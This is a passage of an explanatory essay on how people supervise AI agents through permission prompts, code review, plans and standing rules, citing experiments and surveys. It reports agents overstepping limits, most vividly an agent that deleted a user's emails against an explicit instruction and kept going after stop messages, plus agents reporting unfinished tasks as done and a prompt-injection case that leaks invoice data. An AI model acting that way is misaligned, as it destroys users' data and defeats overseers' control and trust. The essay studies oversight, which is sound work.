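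Time pressure may also matter more after a lot of repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment in which 60 people learned habitual sequences of actions, then pursued goals that sometimes conflicted with the habit. The researchers could explain the participants' behaviour better by assuming that a habit's influence depended on the number of repetitions. If approvals work the same way, an engineer in a hurry would respond differently to her first request of the day than to one that looks like the previous fifty. Applying this result to the oversight of agents is only a guess, because nobody in the experiment was checking a machine's work.

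### A deadline for the person or a pace set by the machine

The students and the pathologists worked to deadlines, but the schedule and the tissue did not change while people thought about them, at least until the bomb threat, so people could decide how to spend their time. The gas network team could not set its own pace, because demand kept changing while the team discussed it and a late answer might no longer fit the problem.

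Rauffet, Said and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, studied what happens when such a process gets harder to control. Twenty students managing the fuel in a simulated aircraft had to keep two tanks near 2,500 units while the engines used fuel and pumps broke down. Each session had three easy minutes, then four minutes with a long pump failure.

The researchers worked out the control modes from the fuel levels. Students who stayed within the limits counted as strategic if they kept a large reserve and tactical if they kept a smaller one. Those who let a tank fall too low counted as opportunistic or scrambled, depending on how far it fell. Of the 26 tactical cases in the easy periods, only three stayed tactical after the pump failed, while nine became strategic, nine opportunistic and five scrambled. Of the 23 strategic cases, 19 stayed strategic.

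This is close to arithmetic, since a fuller tank lasts longer when a pump fails. The experiment cannot show that a mode causes good performance, because the researchers used performance to define the mode. It does illustrate how planning can help when the machine sets the pace, as the students who coped had often built up their reserve while the task was still easy. An engineer can do the same by making and testing a backup before the migration starts.

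Tactical control had some advantages over strategic control. It went with lower oxygen levels in the front of the brain, which the researchers interpreted as less mental strain. They concluded that it was the most efficient mode because it gave satisfactory results with less strain, but a harder task also disrupted it the most.

The table sets out what produced the time pressure in six of the experiments, and what the researchers changed.

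| Experiment | Source of the time pressure | What the researchers changed | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigh and colleagues | A deadline | The time limit, then a sudden diversion | Only a weak link with the time limit |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A deadline | The time limit and AI advice | Worse without AI, and larger errors after bad advice |
| Stanton and colleagues | Changing gas demand | Location and display | Not compared across the modes |
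| Lindbom and colleagues | Developing accidents | The accident | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated air traffic | Difficulty and experience | Worse when people planned with few resources |
| Rauffet and colleagues | Falling fuel levels | Pump failures and a second task | Used to define the modes |

In these six studies, the researchers who varied the time limit used deadlines, and those who let a process set the pace varied something else. An older experiment by Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton (2004) comes closer to combining the two. According to Feigh and colleagues, it linked time pressure to control modes in a changing environment, and its researchers concluded that time pressure and the "worse" modes led to poorer performance. This is the strongest support for the simple reading of Hollnagel, and it comes from the kind of task in which people cannot catch up by working faster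 at the end.

Different experiments apply to an engineer depending on how she oversees her agents. When she approves each action of a single agent, any hurry comes from her own deadline or impatience, and the airline and pathology experiments are the closest comparison. Live monitoring is more like the gas network. Approving the actions of several agents falls between the two, because new requests arrive while she is answering an earlier one.

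No published experiment appears to have classified people supervising language-model agents by control mode. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, review research on human-agent teamwork under time pressure, but they base their advice on earlier studies and two expert workshops. They note that the effect of time pressure depends on expertise as well as the deadline, because experts develop quick rules that often work when information is incomplete. They also argue that meaningful control depends on when people make decisions and how long they have to think. The closest comparison is probably the 22 airline crews studied by Woltjer and colleagues, who all had to supervise automation that failed unexpectedly. Unlike most developers, though, the crews could not pause the automation to think.

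## Why reviewers approve dangerous actions

In a large 2026 experiment, people did very badly at per-action approval, even though the agent waits for their answer. This suggests that a shortage of time is not the main reason supervision fails.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding study in a purpose-built environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

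The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which another AI model checks each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks together would still have let through 110, about one in ten of all the commands.

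Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as more of them arrive.

But fatigue can explain only a small part of the result. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, about 179 of them would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Most testers approved the command even while fresh, so Turan's simulated reviewer, who makes no mistakes while fresh, is a poor model of them.

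The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Random timing would rule out this explanation only if every session was long enough to reach the chosen moment.

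Many fresh testers approved the command, perhaps because they didn't read it or didn't understand it. Some may have trusted the agent over their own doubts, which would be automation bias. Others may have understood the command and not cared. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers looked at the prompt or what they said about it afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

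The testers may have approved dangerous actions because they were indifferent to the outcome. They weren't working on their own code, so a deleted database wouldn't have affected them. They may also have assumed that the study's designers had made it safe. A developer who sees a command that would erase her own files has more reason to check it carefully.

Anthropic also stood to benefit from the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers a week later. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The experiment compares auto mode with typical reviewers, not careful ones. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably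 a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Data from real work support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which partly answers the objection about the test environment. But they chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

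The gap between 13.6% and 89% would probably narrow in real work, but it is so wide that it probably wouldn't close. The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often a developer catches a dangerous command on her own project.

### What the prompt shows

Even a rested, careful reviewer who is worried about her data can approve a dangerous action if the request doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. In 158 of the 290 reports the harm had happened, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could cause it.

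The researchers traced each report to causes in the AI model, the software around it, or the user's review, and many reports had more than one cause. User review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user got a prompt that was hard or impossible to judge.

One of their examples is a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result, run together on a few lines. A user would have to decode it to learn that one word was about to change. Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt shows none of that code.

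In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On the command line, "~" is also shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent didn't mark it as a plain file name, so the command deleted the home directory. A reviewer who wanted the file gone might well have read the command and seen nothing wrong.

Reviewers can't always judge a command by reading it carefully, even with plenty of time. To learn what "python3 setup.py" does, an engineer would have to open setup.py, and then any file that it uses.

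The reports can't show how common the problem is, because people write in public about lost drives and leaked passwords, not about the thousands of prompts they answered correctly. Poor prompts also don't look like the main problem in these counts, since in most of the 105 cases nobody was reading prompts at all. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because they see so many uninformative ones. That is plausible, but they are inferring users' motives, and some users probably just wanted the agent to work faster.

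*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives better, experimental evidence on whether the content of a prompt matters. In its starting case, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. Every visible part of the request is acceptable, since the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The user can see the problem only by connecting the file to the step that created it.

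The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The groups judged the same kinds of request, but each group saw them presented differently.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
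|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as in the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last arrangement, the invoice request included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement didn't include whether this was a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction about summary totals.

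Reviewers with more information were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from the table, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence statement. They may also have become more suspicious, since they approved fewer requests of both kinds.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups made seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

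Better prompts also take more time and effort to review. A reviewer who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence statement. Reviewers rated both fuller presentations as much more demanding than the short one. A company that improved its prompts without reducing their number might therefore tire its reviewers faster.

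Even the best group approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. These reviewers had all the relevant facts, made only 12 decisions and took about half a minute over each, so poor prompts do not fully explain the approvals either. The consequence statements were correct by design, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, as automation bias predicts.

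### How rare the dangerous request is

Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them an advantage over anyone who supervises a real agent. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Rare signals are easier to miss, as in the vigilance studies, and this may explain much of the difference between the two experiments.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the overreach, less than half the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved their dangerous command.

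These participants had no special expertise, but their task was easier in several ways. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. The prompts described each action in everyday terms instead of as a command, and the participants had already judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The experiments differ in too many ways to credit any one of these, but together they strongly suggest that people can refuse an agent.

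The rarity of danger may also make carelessness a reasonable habit. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a reviewer spends 33 seconds on each, as the best group of volunteers did. She would read requests for more than nine hours, on average, to see one dangerous command, and would still have about a one-in-four chance of approving it. A reviewer who has worked this out, or learned it from experience, will skim from the first request of the day, before she is tired.

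Whether skimming is sensible depends on what the one command does. Nine hours of reading would be absurd to stop it from deleting a scratch file, but worthwhile to protect the company's only customer table. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer has to look closely at each request.

### What people do with prompts in everyday work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which reported 93% in an earlier post. On their own, these figures are very weak evidence of approval fatigue, though they are often the first evidence people cite. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject an agent's proposed plan far more often, so they are at least willing to object.

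If the testers refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, 3% of the time, then their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands gives a d′ of about 0.8. In the experiment, the volunteers with the least informative prompt reached 1.3. The comparison is rough, because the groups differ and users refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. Still, a value as low as 0.8 would be expected if most of the testers weren't judging the command at all.

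People describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

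In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or to gain more privileges. If that were true of Anthropic's testers, many more of them should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command. Perhaps people overstate how careful they are. Checking only dangerous requests closely also requires reviewers to recognise the danger in a quick glance first, so they can miss a deletion hidden inside a script.

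Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the cause. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Something else about these developers may explain both their knowledge and their approvals, but warning people about incidents probably wouldn't be enough. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

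Many users see fewer approval prompts than they used to because they have told the agent to stop asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

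At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users were still asked to approve.

### Neglect or a better method

Experienced users might be neglecting their agents, or they might have found a better way to supervise them than clicking through prompts. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with about 750 sessions, more than 40% did. If this were plain neglect, these people should also have stepped in less often. Instead, the share of turns in which they interrupted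 the agent rose from about 5% among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In supervisory control terms, users move from per-action approval to live monitoring as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

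The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she stops approving each action, she has to interrupt to object, so interruptions can rise even if she objects less often overall. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, then interrupting 5% and 9% of turns means interrupting 0.5% and 0.45% of actions, a slightly lower rate for the experienced user. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of actions per turn for the two groups.

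The experienced users are also a self-selected group, because people who dislike the agent or lose work to it tend to leave before reaching 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

Most interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may therefore be actively supervising the quality of the agent's work while paying little attention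 to safety.

Monitoring is less effective when agents work quickly. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, so if an engineer needs 60 seconds to judge a doubtful action, at least half of all turns would end before she decided. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. She could watch those, but few people will watch a log for that long.

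Whether a person can undo the action matters most. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions through its API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. For the other 99%, watching and interrupting is probably the better method, because a late correction only wastes some time. For irreversible actions, it hardly works at all. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most users noticed the damage immediately, yet 40% of the losses with a known outcome were wholly or partly permanent. These reports are public complaints, so they overstate the usual damage, but they show that noticing quickly doesn't help when a file can't be recovered.

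The experienced users' method would be sound if it let reversible actions run and required approval for the others. The usual settings don't separate the two. For example, a rule that allows every Python command allows a script that deletes the customer table as well as one that prints the date. Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other safeguards, such as restricted access or extra review, and none of the 110 comparisons was statistically significant. Those developers also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve. So letting an agent run without approval is reasonable for most of its actions, but many people who do so have neglected to guard against the few dangerous ones.

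### Reviewing the code afterwards

Developers who stop checking an agent's actions could rely on a separate safeguard, checking the code, but attention for that is limited too. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

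The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Because the staff had also grown, there were 3.1 times as many changes to review, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half were approved without comment throughout. Meanwhile, the share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

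The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, the usual sign of faulty code, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change went in. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it gives reason to doubt that less human review means worse software.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen by a factor of 1.4 and pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8, so the company had to remove more faulty changes per developer. If its customers notice faults one by one, the lower share doesn't help them.

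Developers must also notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and with fewer people reading the code, more faults may go unnoticed. When developers do find a fault, they may repair it instead of reverting the change, since agents make repairs easy. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

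A revert rate would miss slow damage too. Code can work and still become so complicated that the next change takes twice as long, and 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. The rate also misses any harm an agent does without changing the code, such as deleting a customer table.

The flat revert rate also has more than one possible explanation. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, perhaps because tests did, in which case the effects of its decline would show up elsewhere. Programmers also review code to learn what their colleagues are building. A team that stopped would lose knowledge of its own software, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost knowledge of their plants, and the revert rate would not reflect the loss until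 something serious broke.

The thinner review doesn't seem to come from special trust in AI. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and controlled for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Reviewers who engaged with AI-written code took some care over it, but they had twice as many pull requests to review.

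One company with generous budgets and a public target may be unusual, but there is evidence of similar strain elsewhere. In a survey of 239 people who review AI-written pull requests, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more to review since such submissions became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the GitHub activity of 224 organizations that develop AI and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-written changes and to 46% on changes with no detected AI use, although people still reviewed about 80% of the latter at least formally.

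## Do people keep more control by deciding before the agent acts?

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command in the middle of their work. One possible response is to ask people earlier, when no action is pending and they can think about plans and rules instead of commands. Before her agent copies any records, the engineer would decide whether it may delete the customer table, while she still has the time that strategic and tactical control require. But this gives her more control only if she uses that time to make a decision and the agent follows it.

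### The argument for anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues make the fullest case for deciding before the agent acts. In what they call anticipatory oversight, a person controls an agent by setting its goals and limits beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards, and mostly leaves it alone in between.

Their main example is a research-group leader whose agent handles her professional mail, dozens of items an hour. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she finds out about problems after the harm is done.

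Suppose an agent declines some of a leader's meeting requests each day, always for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would never have agreed to this, but she might well have approved each refusal. Approving actions one at a time can therefore fail even when the reviewer is alert, well informed and unhurried, because the harm comes from the overall pattern of actions.

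Baum and colleagues propose that the engineer write a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For her migration, the purposes might be to move every customer record and keep the payment page running. The authorisation boundaries would put the old table off limits. The considerations are broader reasons that guide the agent where no rule settles the matter, such as the company's duty to keep customer records. The escalation triggers are conditions under which the agent must hand the decision back to her, for example if the record counts differ. Anticipatory oversight therefore still includes intervention during the work, but on terms the engineer set in advance.

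Managers have long worked this way, setting goals for a subordinate and assessing the results. But a subordinate picks up unwritten expectations from training and colleagues, and the manager can check in conversation whether the subordinate understands them. An agent may not have absorbed these expectations, so the person has to spell out much more.

Nobody can spell out everything in advance, and the proposal doesn't require it. After each stretch of work, the person reads the record, notices what she had failed to write down and revises the agenda. The group leader might realize only from reading the week's refusals that she wanted students to come first.

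This is a philosophical argument without data, and its conditions are hard to meet. The agent has to follow the agenda, and Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda is only a statement of intent if no mechanism can make the agent follow it. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They argue that companies should put off using agents for high-risk work if developers can't yet build systems that meet the conditions.

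Anticipatory oversight removes the time pressure from supervision but leaves most of the work, because the person still has to inspect what the agent did properly afterward. As the volume of AI-written code grew at the software company that He and colleagues studied, this kind of review became much thinner. Reading a week of refusals for a pattern may take less time than approving them one by one, but it is harder because no single item looks wrong.

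### Why users reject more plans than actions

The most direct evidence that people judge better when reviewing plans comes from Claude Code. Its users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

But a plan contains many decisions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, she would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39) without being any more careful with the plan than with the permission requests. Real steps aren't independent and most plans are probably shorter, so this may not explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it.

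Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of drafting one. A user who wants a different file layout can send the plan back for a new version, which takes little effort because the agent hasn't done anything yet. If users kept asking for new versions until they approved one, a 39% rejection rate would mean an average of about 1.6 versions per plan. Refusing a permission request interrupts work already under way, so users have more reason to let small objections go.

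Plans may deserve more objections than permission requests do. An agent writes its plan when it knows least about what the user wants, and a vague request will often produce a plan that doesn't match the user's intent. Most permission requests are probably for routine commands. Users may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or important, in which case they would already be more attentive.

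Plan approval may give people more control. Plans are in ordinary language, and users see far fewer of them than permission requests, so they have less cause for approval fatigue. But a high rejection rate shows only that people object to plans, and they could be objecting to matters of taste while missing a dangerous step. Anthropic's experiment put its dangerous command in a permission prompt. Hiding the same command in the ninth step of a plan would test whether reviewers catch it more often there.

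### Developers who plan with their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, who described four forms of oversight work. In "a priori control", developers configure the agent and write general instructions before giving it a task. In "co-planning", they work out the approach with the agent. The other two forms are monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing its work afterwards ("post hoc review"). The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, which partly explains why the four forms follow that order.

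During co-planning, developers challenged the agent's choices and broke large tasks into pieces they could test separately, rather than only accepting or rejecting its proposals. They thought changing a design took less work than changing finished code. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial code himself. Another had learned from bad experience not to leave everything to the agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later.

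Developers found it hard to know how much to specify. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would build exactly that, but an experienced programmer would realise that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Developers can also easily leave out requirements such as security because they seem obvious. Few developers relied on the agent's settings and standing instructions to fill these gaps. They mostly controlled their agents through prompts, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

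The developers rarely watched the agent at work. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When one developer did catch an agent going wrong, correcting it didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In practice, these developers came fairly close to what Baum and colleagues recommend, which is to decide early and check late.

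The weak point was checking the work afterward. Five of the 17 treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. One said that he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. This undoes much of the benefit of planning, because a plan written before the work can't show whether the agent followed it. The engineer's approved plan might read "check the copy, then delete the old table". If the check keeps failing and the agent skips it, the plan will still list the check.

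The developers relied on passing tests, skimmed code and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to him.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The shortcuts seem reasonable for prototypes and small tasks, and some developers did read every line of code that mattered. They are more dangerous with an agent that runs for hours, since it has more opportunities to depart from its plan. The interviews don't establish how often the shortcuts failed.

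### An experiment with standing rules

A standing rule still applies when the agent departs from its plan, provided that software checks each action against the rule. It should also spare people most of the approval prompts. In the experiment with the simulated day of errands, Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than approving each action.

The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a morning of email, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of travel arrangements. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

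One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had sorted the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending the participant ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these four categories and ran automatically.

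| How people decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Answered prompts chosen by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote standing rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most of the actions that users needed went ahead in all three groups. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but they didn't reliably save time once the time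 to write them was included.

The rules left most decisions for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every rule. Of the 245 times that the assistant overreached in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

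That explains why the rules didn't help, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. If they had approved the 199 prompts at the first group's rate of 40.3%, they would have let through about 80. With the 15 automatic ones, they would then have blocked 61% of the overreach, about the same as the first group. So the whole difference came from how they answered the prompts.

Part of the gap could arise because the prompts reached a different set of people. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information never saw a prompt about it, so those who did may have been more relaxed about privacy. This can't explain the whole gap, because the group still approved 133 of 245 actions, or 54%, even if every action that didn't reach a prompt is counted as a refusal.

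The groups may have differed, since Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later to increase their number. The result was similar among the participants assigned at random from the start, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

Yan doesn't claim to know why the rule-writers approved so much. Perhaps they took a prompt as proof that their rule was working, as when an assistant told to ask before spending money does ask. Nobody has tested this explanation.

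Some of the "overreach" was also welcome. Among participants who approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, as did every rule-writer who was asked. Yan counts an action as overreach if the user hadn't requested it, whether or not it did harm. Excluding the phone call, though, rule-writers still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with only 32% for participants who approved each action.

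The simulated day lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money or messages. Over months of use, people might write better rules, or they might tire of the prompts and answer them with even less care.

### Stating a preference and committing to a decision

The rule "Never buy anything I didn't ask for" limits the agent even if the user is tired or distracted when a purchase comes up, because the user has already decided. "Ask me before you spend money" looks like a similar rule on a settings page, but it only establishes who decides. The user still has to choose when the purchase comes up, with the same temptations as someone who set no rules.

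Yan's participants often knew what they wanted but didn't commit to it. Before the day began, each participant judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered both examples with "never" or both with "do it automatically", but only half of these pairs became the matching rule. Participants also went back on their earlier answers, approving 24 of the 56 overreach actions that reached a prompt after they had answered "never" to a matching example.

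They had good reasons to hesitate. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but it would also have blocked six of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. A single rule for "spending money" can't allow the ride and block the lounge pass. People may also have good reasons to change their minds when they see the details, and "ask" lets them do that.

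The participants' choices about private information are harder to excuse. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know this when they wrote the rule, but people who write standing rules normally don't know what will come up, so a system that relies on rules has to work for people who are unsure.

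Yan suggests making commitment easier. A settings page could show examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to the user, and estimate how often that would happen. Rules could be narrower, so that a user who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow those and still be asked about messages to strangers. Similarly, the engineer could forbid the deletion of one named table without wondering what else the rule might block. For actions that can be undone, the agent could count down for a few seconds and go ahead unless the user cancels.

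All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference in their ratings, although the rule-writers blocked far less. A company that surveyed its staff about their agents could therefore get reassuring answers from people whose rules had almost no effect.

### An instruction and an enforced limit

Even a firm decision doesn't limit the agent if the decision exists only as a sentence in a chat. Yan's paper opens with an example that Ahmed (2026) dates to February 2026 in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had been using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to tidy a small test inbox. It had worked for weeks, so she started using it on her real inbox.

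Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the researcher's posts about the incident. She had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted and archived hundreds of emails without asking. She sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes by hand.

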